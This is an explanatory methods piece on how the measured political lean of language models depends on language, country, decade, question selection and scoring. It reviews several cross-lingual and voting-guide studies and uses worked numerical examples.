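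### When the same answer means different things

A set of questions may lack measurement invariance when used in another country, language or decade. Survey researchers say a set has this property if people with the same underlying position give the same answers whichever group they belong to. When a single question fails this test, they call the failure differential item functioning.

In an invented example, people in two countries say whether the government should pay for everyone's health care, and their answers to other economic questions place them on the left, in the centre or on the right.

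| Share who agree | Left (−1) | Centre (0) | Right (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Country B | 96% | 92% | 88% |

Following the general form given in *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes*, the expected answer in country $j$ is

$$Y_j = \tau_j + \lambda_j \eta$$

where $\eta$ is the underlying position, $\tau_j$ is the answer of someone in the centre and $\lambda_j$ is how much the answer changes with position. In country A, $Y = 50 - 40\eta$, and in country B, $Y = 92 - 4\eta$.

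Now suppose a model agrees in 90% of repeated runs. Solving for its position gives

$$\eta_A = \frac{90 - 50}{-40} = -1 \qquad \eta_B = \frac{90 - 92}{-4} = +0.5$$

The model answers like the left in country A and like someone right of centre in country B. The second result is fragile, because a change of two points in the model's agreement would move it back to the centre. In country B, a person's answer to the question reveals almost nothing about their politics.

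Researchers can compare how strongly views go together across countries only if the factor loadings ($\lambda$) match, and comparing averages also requires matching intercepts ($\tau$). According to *Clusters of cultures*, researchers who test this usually conclude that country averages are not fully comparable. For example, two earlier studies found that Hungarians held strongly traditional attitudes to gender roles, while *Differences in Gender Norms Between Countries* found them the second most egalitarian public in Central and Eastern Europe, after the Czechs. The studies used different questions and sets of countries.

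Comparability can also change from year to year. *Education and Attitudes Toward Migration in a Cross Country Perspective* examined a three-item index of opposition to migration. All three items were comparable for Belgium in 2014, but only one was in 2010, 2012 and 2016.

The political scientist Christian Welzel and his colleagues argue that these tests are not decisive because they penalise questions on which countries really do differ. They prefer to check whether a country's score predicts what it ought to predict. Their critics reply that this check already assumes the scores are comparable. Language models add a further difficulty because a model has no country, so the measurer has to choose whose $\tau$ and $\lambda$ to use. Any description of a model as "left-wing" therefore needs to state by whose standards.

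### Changing the language of the test

In 2023, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic published GlobalOpinionQA, an early attempt to look beyond American opinion. It combined 2,556 questions from two international survey programmes with the answers people gave in each country. The model they tested answered most like people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into another language did not reliably bring its answers closer to those of that language's speakers.

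In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) used open-ended requests instead of survey answers. They gathered 13,374 news articles, grouped them by subject with software, and picked 30 issues about China from American outlets and 30 about the United States from Chinese outlets. They combined these issues with 100 of IssueBench's writing templates and its three framings, in English and Chinese, to make 36,000 prompts. Four models answered every prompt, and an AI judge rated the replies as in IssueBench.

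The table shows the share of favourable replies minus the share of unfavourable ones, calculated from their results, in percentage points.

| | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
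| Qwen-3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

All four models were more favourable on China issues in Chinese than in English. Three of them, including GPT-4o-mini, went from critical of China in English to supportive in Chinese, so testing them in only one language would give a misleading picture of their lean. Language changed the spread of replies a little more than whether a model came from the United States or China (an average divergence of 0.066 against 0.056, where 0 means identical).

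Lim and Röttger conclude that English prompts favour the United States and Chinese prompts favour China. The second claim is well supported. But on US issues, only the two Chinese models became more negative in Chinese, while the two American ones became more positive. One reason may be that the "US issues" include closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States, and the role of giant pandas in diplomacy. Writing favourably about either isn't really pro-American. Each country's issues also came from the other country's press, so the set covers what foreign journalists notice more than what Americans or Chinese people argue about at home. Newer models may also behave differently from the old ones tested.

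A question set based on American parties would miss these differences. Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) describes another pattern it would miss, from a Meta Oversight Board study that found leading chatbots far more willing to criticise democratic leaders than authoritarian ones.

### Translated quizzes and the problem of the translation

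Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the official English, Spanish and French versions of the Political Compass Test, four times each. Every model scored on the economic left in every language, and 14 of the 15 results were also libertarian. The order of the models was much less stable across languages. On economics, Mistral Large was the least left-wing of the five in English (−4.87) and the most left-wing in Spanish (−6.59).

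In Spanish and French, four or five of the ten pairs of models reversed their English order, depending on the language and axis. All four reversals on the Spanish economic axis involved Mistral Large. Some of the other reversals mean little because the models were nearly tied in English. For example, the three OpenAI models were within 0.07 points of one another on the English economic axis.

The basic comparison can't show whether a shift comes from the language or from the way the questionnaire was translated. If a Spanish statement is slightly stronger than the English one, a model with stable views will still answer it differently. Levy Yeyati and colleagues therefore used the translation program DeepL to produce new Spanish and French versions. The new Spanish version worded 55 of the 62 statements differently, yet the results were similar. Of the 13 language shifts that had been robust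 to the choice of items, 12 kept their direction and remained robust.

They then reworded all three versions by translating them into German and back. GPT-3.5 had scored 2.1 points further right on economics in Spanish than in English, but that difference disappeared after the rewording. The other four models all scored clearly further left in Spanish, which only Mistral Large had done before. Rewording the English test alone moved four models' economic scores 0.9 to 2.5 points to the right, though the researchers collected those answers in a separate session.

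So the scores depend on the language, but that isn't enough to conclude that Spanish makes a particular model more left-wing. Another quiz, the Political Coordinates Test, also gave different scores in different languages, but for different models and sometimes in the opposite direction. Debevc and colleagues, who ran the Political Compass in 14 languages, similarly attribute the differences to drift in the measurement rather than to distinct cultural reasoning. However, Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Weeber and colleagues that used 239 statements from voting guides in five Western European languages and found very few significant differences.

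In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write passages instead of answering quizzes. The passages covered 14 topics in 16 languages, or 2,464 combinations of model, topic and language. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for one side, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. The researchers trained software to tell the model's own "for" and "against" passages apart, then used it to place the neutral ones between them on a scale from −1 to +1. They call the average position of the neutral passages the neutral point.

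On all 14 topics, the neutral point varied more between languages than between models, typically about three times as much. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12%. Nearly all of the language effect was specific to a topic, so a tester can't correct for it by adding a fixed amount to every Thai or Arabic score. But the systematic variation was only 12% of the total. The other 88% came from differences between the ten prompts within a combination, which is a strong reason not to judge a model by one prompt in any language.

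One reason for caution about the language effect is that all 11 models received the same translated phrases, so one awkward translation could have moved all of them together. Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge this and, as a partial check, compared synonyms within a language. Swapping synonyms moved the neutral point by 0.16 units, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model. To explain the whole language effect, translation problems would have to move the neutral point more than a synonym swap does, which is possible but not the most likely explanation.

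The other reason is that the scale itself can change. Suppose a model's neutral passages sit at 0 on some fixed scale in both English and Thai. In English its arguments for and against sit at +2 and −2, so the neutral passages are halfway between them. In Thai its arguments against are less forceful, at −1, which moves the midpoint to +0.5. The neutral passages, still at 0, now appear to lean against. The researchers regard this design as a control, because it compares each model with its own account of the two sides. But it is also a weakness when comparing languages, because it creates a new scale for each one.

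### Six models on 107 Swedish issues

The best available test for a country with its own party system is *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), by a team led by Chalmers University of Technology. The team tested six models in Swedish shortly before the September 2026 election, using 97 propositions from three popular online voting guides and ten of its own. The list is closely tied to Swedish politics. It covers whether wolf hunting should increase, whether owners of independent schools should be allowed to make a profit and whether all of Sweden should have the same electricity price area.

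The researchers combined the 107 propositions with 77 of IssueBench's templates and three framings, for 24,717 prompts per model. An AI judge rated each reply, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each proposition into a position $b$ from −2 (against) to +2 (for). The voting guides supplied each party's position $p$ on the 97 propositions. The distance between a model and a party is then

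$$D = \frac{1}{97}\sum_{i=1}^{97} |b_i - p_i|$$

The Social Democrats, the largest party, were closest to all six models, at distances of 1.45 to 1.52. Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates. But after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models often end up "somewhere towards the middle of the Swedish political landscape".

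The distances are weak evidence for that, though it may be true. The voting guides coded parties as −2, −1, +1 or +2, with no zero. A model that wrote perfectly balanced text about everything would always have $b = 0$, so its distance from any party would be the average absolute value of that party's codes, which must be between 1 and 2. All 48 distances in the study fall within that range, from 1.45 to 1.92.

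Mild support for every proposition could produce the same numbers. Suppose a party strongly agrees with half the propositions and strongly disagrees with the rest, and a model scores +0.7 on all of them. The model's distance from the party is 1.3 on the first half and 2.7 on the second. The average is 2.0, the same as a balanced model would get.

The models do seem to argue for whatever proposal the user names. The supposedly neutral prompts included requests such as an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites a favourable answer. None of the six models wrote mostly against any of the 107 propositions. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender, a socially liberal proposal, and +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act, a conservative one. A model with this habit will look centrist on any list with enough proposals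 from both sides.

The differences between models are more convincing, because all six had the same prompts. Grok scored −0.46 on a third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the act, so it was more conservative than the others whichever way the proposition pointed. It also scored +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, against an average of −0.03 for the rest. (The AI judge's ratings still await a planned check by human coders.)

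### What this says about leans measured on US lists

Bruinsma and colleagues contrast their result with IssueBench, where the models were mostly closer to Democratic voters. They suggest that Sweden's politics are further left than America's, so a model left of centre in America can be in the middle in Sweden. This is plausible and fits the health care example above.

But the two studies also differ in almost everything else. The American comparison used 20 issues, two parties and the views of voters, while the Swedish one used 97 issues, eight parties and official party positions. With only two parties, a model is always closer to one of them unless it is exactly halfway between them. The European evidence also varies, since Chen and colleagues used votes in three other parliaments and placed models on the centre-left.

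A lean measured on a US list therefore shows where a model stands between Democrats and Republicans, but it doesn't show that the model favours the left in Sweden. The American finding could still be correct despite the Swedish result. To find out how much of the difference between the two results comes from politics, researchers could give the same models both countries' propositions, along with a reversed version of each, and compare the answers with party positions coded in the same way.

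In October 2025, OpenAI said that early results from its political bias test showed the main axes of bias to be consistent across regions, which suggested that the framework would work globally. It gave no regional figures. If the axes are the five faults its grader looks for, the claim is reasonable, because a chatbot can dismiss a user's view or cover only one side in any country.

The same kinds of fault can appear in different amounts across countries and languages, though. The effect of language has been found to differ by topic, so it is risky to predict a Hindi score from an English one. The 100 topics also came partly from US party platforms and are not the ones that most divide Iraq or Sweden. Even a grader that works in every country can pass a model that hasn't been tested on the topics contested there. OpenAI could support its claim by publishing scores for each country on topics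 chosen by people who live there.

### How questions age

Moving a set to another decade causes much the same problems as moving it to another country. Gallup has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages. The last two columns show whether the question counts as contested under the thresholds used earlier.

| Year | All | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Even split (40–60%)? | Gap of at least 30 points? |
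|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 27% | 33% | 16% | 17 points | No | No |
| 2011 | 53% | 69% | 28% | 41 points | Yes | Yes |
| 2021 | 70% | 83% | 55% | 28 points | No | No |
| 2025 | 68% | 88% | 41% | 47 points | No | Yes |

A tester who used the gap rule would have left the question out in 1996, included it in 2011, dropped it in 2021 and put it back in 2025. A model that always answered yes would have disagreed with majorities of both parties in 1996, agreed with only the Democratic majority in 2011, agreed with majorities of both parties in 2021, and agreed with only the Democratic majority again in 2025.

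Movement towards consensus was also uneven. A tester who dropped the question for good in 2021, because the parties seemed to be converging, would have missed the later fall in Republican support.

Debevc and colleagues know of no substantial revision to the Political Compass's statements or their weights since 2001. One statement is that possessing marijuana for personal use shouldn't be a criminal offence. On the related question of whether marijuana should be legal, Gallup found 34% of Americans in favour in 2001 and 70% in 2023. Agreeing with the statement put a person on the libertarian side of American public opinion in 2001 and is now close to the mainstream, but it still earns the same points.

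An unchanged quiz can show that a model's answers have changed, but not whether they changed relative to the public, whose views also changed. For example, a model that followed American opinion perfectly from 2001 to 2023 would appear to have become more libertarian on marijuana.

### Comparing periods when the questions change

Political scientists had to solve this problem long before chatbots existed. The simplest solution is to repeat some questions word for word in every survey. Researchers can use these anchor items to measure how opinion has changed, while replacing the other questions as politics changes.

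Few questions stay in use for decades, however, so researchers often have to link periods in steps. The American political scientist James Stimson did this to estimate what he called policy mood, the public's general preference for more liberal or more conservative policy, for each year since the early 1950s. He compared answers to each question only with answers to the same question in other years. If support for the liberal answer rises from 40% to 50%, the ratio is 1.25, whatever the question was about.

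Suppose one question ran in 2001 and 2011 and another in 2011 and 2021, so that no question covers the whole period. The liberal share rose from 40% to 50% on the first and fell from 60% to 54% on the second. Linking them gives

$$\frac{50}{40} \times \frac{54}{60} = 1.25 \times 0.9 = 1.125$$

and the estimated liberal mood in 2021 is 12.5% above its 2001 level. Stimson's full method averages over many questions and gives more weight to those that move with the common trend.

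The calculation that chains one question to another works only if both reflect the same underlying mood. Support for same-sex marriage rose during years when support for government spending went up and down, so a chain that switched between them would mostly reflect the change of subject. A single average over social and economic items has the same weakness when a tester uses it to track a model over time.

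Bridging is the more general term for connecting measurements through questions or respondents they share. Ibrahim and colleagues used it to join surveys that mostly asked different things. Only 152 of their 1,378 items appeared in two or more survey programmes, and the common scale depends on those 152 to link the surveys. After estimating how each item relates to the scale, they kept those estimates fixed so researchers can add a survey from 2030 by matching its questions to the old ones.

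Their data also show how easily a bridge can fail. On social liberalism, consecutive rounds of surveys that repeat their questions differed by an average of only 0.02 to 0.13 standard deviations. The 2018 and 2023 rounds of the International Social Survey Programme, which asked largely different questions, differed by 0.68, and in the same direction in 21 of 23 countries. Opinion is unlikely to have moved that far in so many countries within five years, so most of the difference probably came from the questions. Where surveys shared only one or two questions with the rest, the statistical model could place liberal answers at the conservative end of the scale. It did this with some of the Dutch and German election studies before the researchers fixed the direction of each question in advance.

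### A fixed core with a refreshed list

Someone who tests language models every year can combine a fixed list of questions with a refreshed one. A fixed list goes out of date, while a refreshed one makes scores hard to compare between years. Using both takes more work but avoids most of these problems. For example, a tester could keep 40 core questions unchanged and replace up to 60 others each year with ones that are currently contested. The core score would show whether models' answers had changed, and the full score would measure their lean on current issues.

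To connect the full scores, the tester can give the old and new lists to the same models. This is easier with models than with people, because a tester can rerun a stored copy of an open-weight model years later but can't ask the public of 2001 about a dispute from 2026. Closed models are less useful for this because companies withdraw them.

Here is an invented example, in which five stored models act as the bridge.

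| | 2026 list | 2027 list |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five stored models | −0.30 | −0.42 |
| A company's current model that year | −0.30 | −0.36 |

The stored models haven't changed, so the 0.12 drop in their average must come from the new questions. Adding 0.12 to the 2027 model's score corrects for this and gives −0.24 on the 2026 scale. The company's model therefore moved 0.06 to the right, although its uncorrected score fell by 0.06.

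This correction assumes that the new questions shift every model by about the same amount. If the five stored models' shifts ranged from −0.02 to −0.22, the bridge is too imprecise to detect a change of 0.06, and the tester should report that the direction is unknown. The bridge should also leave out questions about events that happened after the older models' training ended, such as a recent war.

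The core questions will also go out of date. Before seeing any results, the tester could publish a rule for retiring them, such as dropping a question after majorities of both parties have agreed on it for five years in a row. Retired questions should stay in the yearly run without counting towards the score, because the marriage figures show that a question can become contested again. If the score compares models with voters, pollsters also have to ask the core questions again every few years to keep the voters' answers current.

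## Testing how much a result depends on the questions chosen

After choosing a list of questions for one country and one year, a researcher still needs to know whether another reasonable list would have given a different score. They can estimate this by rescoring the same answers with parts of the list removed or reweighted. Political scientists used this method on voting guides years before anyone tested chatbots with political quizzes.

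### What voting guides show about selection

A voting guide is an online quiz that compares a voter's answers with the parties' positions and recommends the closest party. *Voting Aid Applications and the Effect of Statement Selection* (Walgrave, Nuytemans and Pepermans, 2009) cites a comparison of two Dutch guides from the 2006 election. Of the people who used both, 43% got the same advice from each. One guide recommended the Socialist Party to 28% of users and the other to 12%.

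Voting guides can differ in more than their statements, so Walgrave and colleagues varied only the statements. They started with 50 that political scientists had written for a Belgian guide in 2007 and balanced across issues and between left and right. The parties had stated their positions on all 50, and 1,000 Dutch-speaking Belgians had answered them in a telephone survey. The published guide used 36 of them. There are about 937 billion ways to choose 36 statements from 50, so the researchers drew 500,000 selections at random and worked out which party each selection would have recommended to each respondent.

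| Party or alliance | Vote share in 2007 | Average share of recommendations | Standard deviation across selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christian democrats | 29.6% | 16.0% | 4.1 points |
| Socialists | 16.3% | 39.2% | 7.2 points |
| Vlaams Belang (far right) | 19.0% | 12.5% | 3.6 points |
| Liberals | 18.8% | 6.8% | 3.9 points |
| Greens | 6.3% | 3.8% | 2.5 points |

The Christian democrats' share of recommendations ranged from 5% to 32% depending on which questions were selected, and the liberals' from 0.3% to 23%. These extremes are a little misleading, because the lowest and highest of half a million selections are bound to be unusual. Going by the standard deviation, about 95% of selections gave the Christian democrats between 8% and 24%. That is still a threefold difference, even though experts had balanced the pool of questions and the parties had accepted it.

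The experiment probably understates how much the result depends on the choice of statements. Any two selections of 36 from the same 50 share at least 22 statements, which keeps their results close together. For a simple average, drawing 36 new statements each time from a much larger pool would give a spread about 1.9 times as wide, but this factor is only a rough guide here because shares of recommendations are not simple averages. The selections also could not include any subject missing from the original 50.

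Weighting the statements by how much space each party gave the issue in its manifesto increased the average standard deviation from 4.3 to 5.5 points. About three quarters of that increase came from the liberals, so weighting may not have this effect in general.

Lefevere and Walgrave (2014), in *A perfect match?*, then studied which selections of statements match voters and parties better. Their benchmark was the left-right model of voting, which matches left-wing voters with left-wing parties and right-wing voters with right-wing ones. Including more statements about left and right brought the Belgian guide's advice closer to that benchmark, but it also favoured parties with more extreme positions. Parties also lost recommendations when the guide had more statements on the issues most salient for them, according to Varadzinová's summary in *Designing a VAA* (2014). In 2009, Walgrave and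 colleagues had instead expected parties to gain from statements on the issues they are known for. A measurer therefore shouldn't assume that adding a party's favourite subjects to a list helps that party.

Varadzinová suggests testing a guide on voters before launch and removing statements that favour some parties. This is risky advice for anyone measuring a model, because someone who removes statements based on whom they favour is choosing the result, and could keep removing them until the score reaches zero.

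### Choosing questions to get a result

In *Recommender Systems for Democracy*, Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues (2025) tested how far a dishonest designer could skew voting recommendations by choosing the questions. They used data from Smartvote, a 75-question Swiss voting guide that about 20% of eligible voters used in 2023. For each party in the canton of St. Gallen, they built shorter questionnaires from the questions that helped that party most, then recalculated every voter's recommendations.

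Using the 12 questions most favourable to the Green Party raised its share of top recommendations by 120%. The largest gain found for any party was 261%, which would take a party from 2% of recommendations to just over 7%. A designer can also get a milder effect by adding questions that closely resemble a favourable one, since asking a question and its negation doubles its weight.

Berdoz and colleagues rate this kind of cherry-picking as high in impact but low in likelihood. It requires data on how voters and candidates answer, which a designer normally doesn't have when writing the questions. AI companies mostly avoid this obstacle, because they can test thousands of draft questions on their own model in an afternoon and publish the list on which it looks most neutral. There is no evidence that any company has done this, but readers can't rule it out from the published score.

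The numbers assigned to the answers can matter as much as the questions. In *Hidden Distances*, Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues (2026) examined a 29-question Danish voting guide that treats the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" as equal to the step from neutral to "agree". When they doubled the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" and reran the matching with the same answers for 10,000 simulated voters, the top candidate changed for 37.7% of them and the top party for 21.9%. In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) similarly found that advice from the Dutch guide StemWijzer depends strongly on how the guide calculates a match.

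A lean score has the same weakness. Suppose a model agrees with the left on two issues and strongly agrees with the right on a third. If "agree" counts as 1 and "strongly agree" as 2, the model scores zero. The score leans right if "strongly agree" counts as 3 instead, and left if it counts as 1.5.

However, the sizes of these effects don't carry over directly to models. A voting guide recommends whichever party or candidate is closest, so a tiny change in distance can switch the advice. A lean score is an average over every issue, so it should usually change more gradually.

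### Running the same checks on a model

All of these checks reuse answers the measurer has already collected, so they require almost no extra work. The six-issue example from the start shows how they work. Its stances were −0.8 on a carbon tax, −0.6 on abortion, −0.1 on police funding, +0.5 on rent control, +0.4 on nuclear power and +0.3 on free trade, and their average was −0.05.

The first step is to score the model on many subsets of the issues. With six issues, a measurer can try all 20 sets of three, which give scores from −0.5 to +0.4. The two analysts who reported −0.5 and +0.4 had used the two most extreme sets, while 13 of the 20 scores are within 0.2 of zero. With 100 issues there are too many subsets to try them all, but a few thousand random ones are enough. The measurer should draw whole issues, with all their items, because items on the same issue tend to get similar answers.

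Dropping one topic at a time shows whether a single topic is responsible for the result. Without the carbon tax, the example's score becomes +0.10, and without rent control it becomes −0.16. If dropping one topic makes a model's lean disappear, the report should name that topic.

Reweighting by salience requires a source for the weights, and different sources will give different weights. Suppose an opinion poll about the most important issues gives weights of 1, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, in the order above, and chat logs give 1, 2, 1, 4, 1 and 3. The score is −0.11 with the poll weights and +0.10 with the chat-log weights.

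The measurer should also vary the rule for deciding which questions count as contested. Suppose a partisan-gap rule excludes rent control and nuclear power, while an even-split rule excludes the carbon tax and abortion. The score is then −0.30 under the first rule and +0.28 under the second.

| Check on the constructed model | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of salience weights | −0.11 | +0.10 |
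| Dropping one issue at a time | −0.16 | +0.10 |
| Two criteria for a contested question | −0.30 | +0.28 |
| All 20 three-issue subsets | −0.50 | +0.40 |

A report on this model should give the range next to the average and conclude that the direction of any lean is unknown. Calling the model left-leaning would be much safer if the score had stayed between −0.4 and −0.2 under every check.

The measurer should choose the alternative weights and criteria before seeing the scores. Otherwise it's easy to include only the alternatives that don't change the main result. Even then, the range of results covers only the issues in the pool.

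### Sampling error over issues

A measurer can also treat the six issues as a sample from a larger population of political issues, and ask how much the average would vary from one sample to the next. The standard error is the standard deviation of the stances divided by the square root of the number of issues:

$$SE = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{0.547}{\sqrt{6}} \approx 0.22$$

With only six issues, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors on each side of the average, so it runs from about −0.62 to +0.52. The standard deviation of the 20 subset scores is also 0.22, the same as the standard error. The two always match when each subset contains exactly half of the issues, so random halves are a convenient way to estimate the standard error without a formula.

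Repeating the same prompts can't narrow this interval much. If the model's answers on a single issue vary with standard deviation $\sigma_w$ from run to run, its true stances vary with standard deviation $\sigma_b$ from issue to issue, and the measurer asks about each of $n$ issues $r$ times, then

$$SE^2 = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nr}$$

More runs per issue shrink only the second term. If $\sigma_b = 0.547$ and $\sigma_w = 0.3$, the standard error is 0.25 with one run per issue and 0.22 with either a hundred or a million. Adding issues shrinks both terms. If new issues are as varied as these six, 24 issues would halve the standard error, and an interval of ±0.1 would require nearly 120 issues.

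The number of prompts in a study is therefore a poor guide to its precision. IssueBench used 1,000 templates per issue, but its comparison with American voters covered only 20 issues, and the models were closer to Democrats on 17 of them. If those 20 were a random sample, the 95% interval for the share of all issues on which the models are closer to Democrats would run from about 62% to 97%. That would be enough to conclude that the models are closer to Democrats on most issues, but not to estimate the share precisely.

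Those 20 issues weren't a random sample, and hardly any item set is, because there is no register of all political issues to draw from. Curators pick issues that come to mind, that pollsters have asked about or that a website lists. If they systematically overlook some kinds of issue, the interval will be in the wrong place, and a longer list chosen in the same way will only make it narrower. The formula also gives too narrow an interval when issues are related. A model's stances on abortion, same-sex marriage and sex education probably go together, so the three provide less information than three unrelated issues would.

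The formula gives too wide an interval when a researcher tests every motion from one year of a parliament and makes claims only about those motions, because there is then no sampling error over issues. Sampling error applies again if the researcher describes the model as left-leaning in general.

Comparisons between models are usually more precise than either model's own score. Suppose a second model's stances on the six issues are −0.6, −0.5, +0.2, +0.5, +0.6 and +0.4, which average +0.10. Each model's interval extends well below and above zero. But the second model is further right than the first on five issues and level with it on the sixth. The average difference across the six issues is 0.15, with a standard error of only 0.04 and a 95% interval from about +0.04 to +0.26. The measurer could reasonably report that the second model is to the right of the first without knowing whether either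 one leans left or right.

### Which items carry information

So far every issue has counted as equally informative unless the measurer set a weight. Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational and psychological testing, estimates from the answers themselves how much each item reveals. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a respondent at position $\theta$ agrees with item $i$ is

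$$P_i(\theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_i(\theta - b_i)}}$$

Suppose $\theta$ runs from left to right and agreement is the right-wing answer. Then $b_i$ is the position at which a respondent is equally likely to agree or disagree, and $a_i$, the discrimination, is how steeply agreement rises around that position. The item's information, which is how much it helps to locate a respondent at $\theta$, is

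$$I_i(\theta) = a_i^2 \, P_i(\theta)\,[1 - P_i(\theta)]$$

Here are three invented items and a respondent in the centre, at $\theta = 0$.

| Item | $a$ | $b$ | Chance of agreeing | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates left from right near the centre | 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Divides people about equally within both parties | 0.3 | 0 | 50% | 0.02 |
| Appeals only to the far right | 2 | 3 | 0.2% | 0.01 |

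About 100 items like the third would provide as much information about this respondent as one item like the first. The second item would pass an even-split rule but is nearly useless for placing anyone on a left-right scale. The third item becomes useful for a respondent near $\theta = 3$, so a test meant for very different models needs items with a range of $b$ values.

Keeping only the items with high discrimination can remove contested issues, though. This version of the theory assumes that a single dimension explains the answers, so an issue that divides the country by region or religion gets a low $a$ and drops out, even if people argue bitterly about it. The remaining items would also tend to show a larger lean, as the Pew questions did when filtered by partisan gap.

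In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) used item response theory to separate language models' tendency to avoid answering from their political lean. They wrote 105 statements about American economic and social issues, which eight experts and peers reviewed. They then trained a liberal and a conservative version of both GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. The resulting six models, including the two originals, each responded to every statement 105 times in free text. Another model sorted the responses into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer".

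The analysis has two stages. In the first, the two-parameter formula gives the probability that a model avoids a statement. (The published formula has a minus sign in the denominator where the standard one has a plus, which would produce impossible probabilities.) In the second, a related formula for ordered answers estimates the lean of the responses that took a position. It lets the distance between "agree" and "strongly agree" differ from item to item, so the researchers didn't have to assume a spacing, which the Danish guide does assume.

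| Version | GPT-3.5: responses avoiding a position | Llama: responses avoiding a position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | 55.0% |
| Liberal | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| Conservative | 1.7% | 12.6% |

Wachter and colleagues conclude that some widely used models, GPT-3.5 in particular, are far less ideologically biased than earlier studies claimed. GPT-3.5 did rarely take sides in this format, with positions on an average of only about 8 of the 105 statements per run, but a model can avoid taking positions and still have a lean. The statements it took a position on may well have been the less controversial ones. A response that neither agrees nor disagrees can also give a slanted account of the two sides, which the classification would miss. Separating the analysis into two stages is still a real improvement over coding refusals as zero or filling them in at random.

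The estimate of lean depends on the researchers' idea of the two sides. During the test, they instructed the liberal versions to reflect social justice, equality, inclusivity and "support for democratic ideals", and the conservative versions to reflect individual responsibility, family values, limited government and patriotism. Many conservatives would object to seeing democratic ideals only on the liberal list, and many liberals consider themselves patriots. An item has high discrimination in this study if it separates models built to fit these descriptions, whether or not it separates actual voters.

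The number of responses doesn't solve this problem, because the 630 responses to each statement come from only six models, four of which the researchers had deliberately made partisan. Wachter and colleagues describe the original Llama model, which scored between its liberal and conservative versions, as balanced. But a model could be noticeably left of the average voter and still fall between those two versions. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference models strongly affects the outcome. A better calibration would estimate $a$ and $b$ from a representative sample of voters' answers to the same 105 statements, and then place the models on the voters' scale.

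### Combining several instruments

Researchers who are unsure about one set of questions can also combine it with other kinds of measurement. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combined four methods to rank 20 chatbots. Rozado wrote the report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that promotes economic opportunity and individual liberty.

- **Vocabulary.** Rozado collected 1,000 two-word phrases typical of Democrats in Congress and 1,000 typical of Republicans, and measured whose usage each model's writing resembled more.
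- **Policy proposals.** Each model wrote 30 recommendations on each of 27 topics, and GPT-4o mini labelled them left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning.
- **Public figures.** Each model wrote 15 texts about each of 290 politicians, judges and journalists, and GPT-4o mini labelled them positive, neutral or negative.
- **Quizzes.** Each model took three quizzes ten times each, including the Political Compass Test.

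Rozado standardised the results of each method and averaged them. If $x_{mk}$ is model $m$'s result on method $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the average and standard deviation of all results on that method, the index is

$$R_m = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \frac{x_{mk} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Of the 20 models tested, Gemma 1.1 2B, a small Google model, scored as the least biased and Gemini 1.5 Flash as the most biased. All 20 are now old, but the study's design is still instructive.

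Averaging reduces errors that are specific to one method. If a quiz includes an issue on which one model is unusual, that issue accounts for at most a quarter of the model's index. Rozado's methods are also more varied than a collection of quizzes, since three of them use free text and one doesn't need an AI judge. All four placed the chatbots left of centre on average, which is better evidence than another four quizzes would have been.

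The methods still share some sources of error. The vocabulary method used the same texts as the proposals and public-figures methods. GPT-4o mini labelled the results for two of the four, so if it mistakes mildly left-wing proposals for centrist ones, it may judge texts about politicians with the same slant. Rozado also describes the analysis as mostly American in standpoint. By the formula given earlier for correlated quizzes, four methods whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth only 1.6 independent ones. (Again, nobody has measured the real correlation.)

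Standardising also removes the zero point, so the index, like the correlations between quizzes, can rank models but can't show that any of them leans left. Evidence of a left lean has to come from the separate results, which depend on where each method sets its zero. The vocabulary method's zero is doubtful, because a model that Rozado had trained to be right-wing used only slightly more Republican phrases than Democratic ones. Rozado suggests that Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English, in which case even a neutral writer would seem to lean Democratic.

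An average can also hide useful disagreement between methods. Base models, which have not yet been trained to be chatbots, scored near the centre on the quizzes but slightly left on the other three methods. Rozado suspects that their often incoherent answers add noise to the quiz results. He published the four sets of results as well as the combined index, and acknowledges that a different mixture of methods might produce a different ranking.

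### What a report has to disclose

A reader can judge an item set only if the report on it includes the following:

- where the candidate questions came from, the criterion for calling them contested, who applied it, and which candidates they rejected
- the exact wording of every item, or the writing instructions and a sample if the rest must stay private
- the number of separate issues as well as the number of prompts, and the weight of each issue
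- how the measurer coded answers, including which side each answer counts for, the spacing between options and the treatment of refusals
- whose centre the zero point represents, in which country and year
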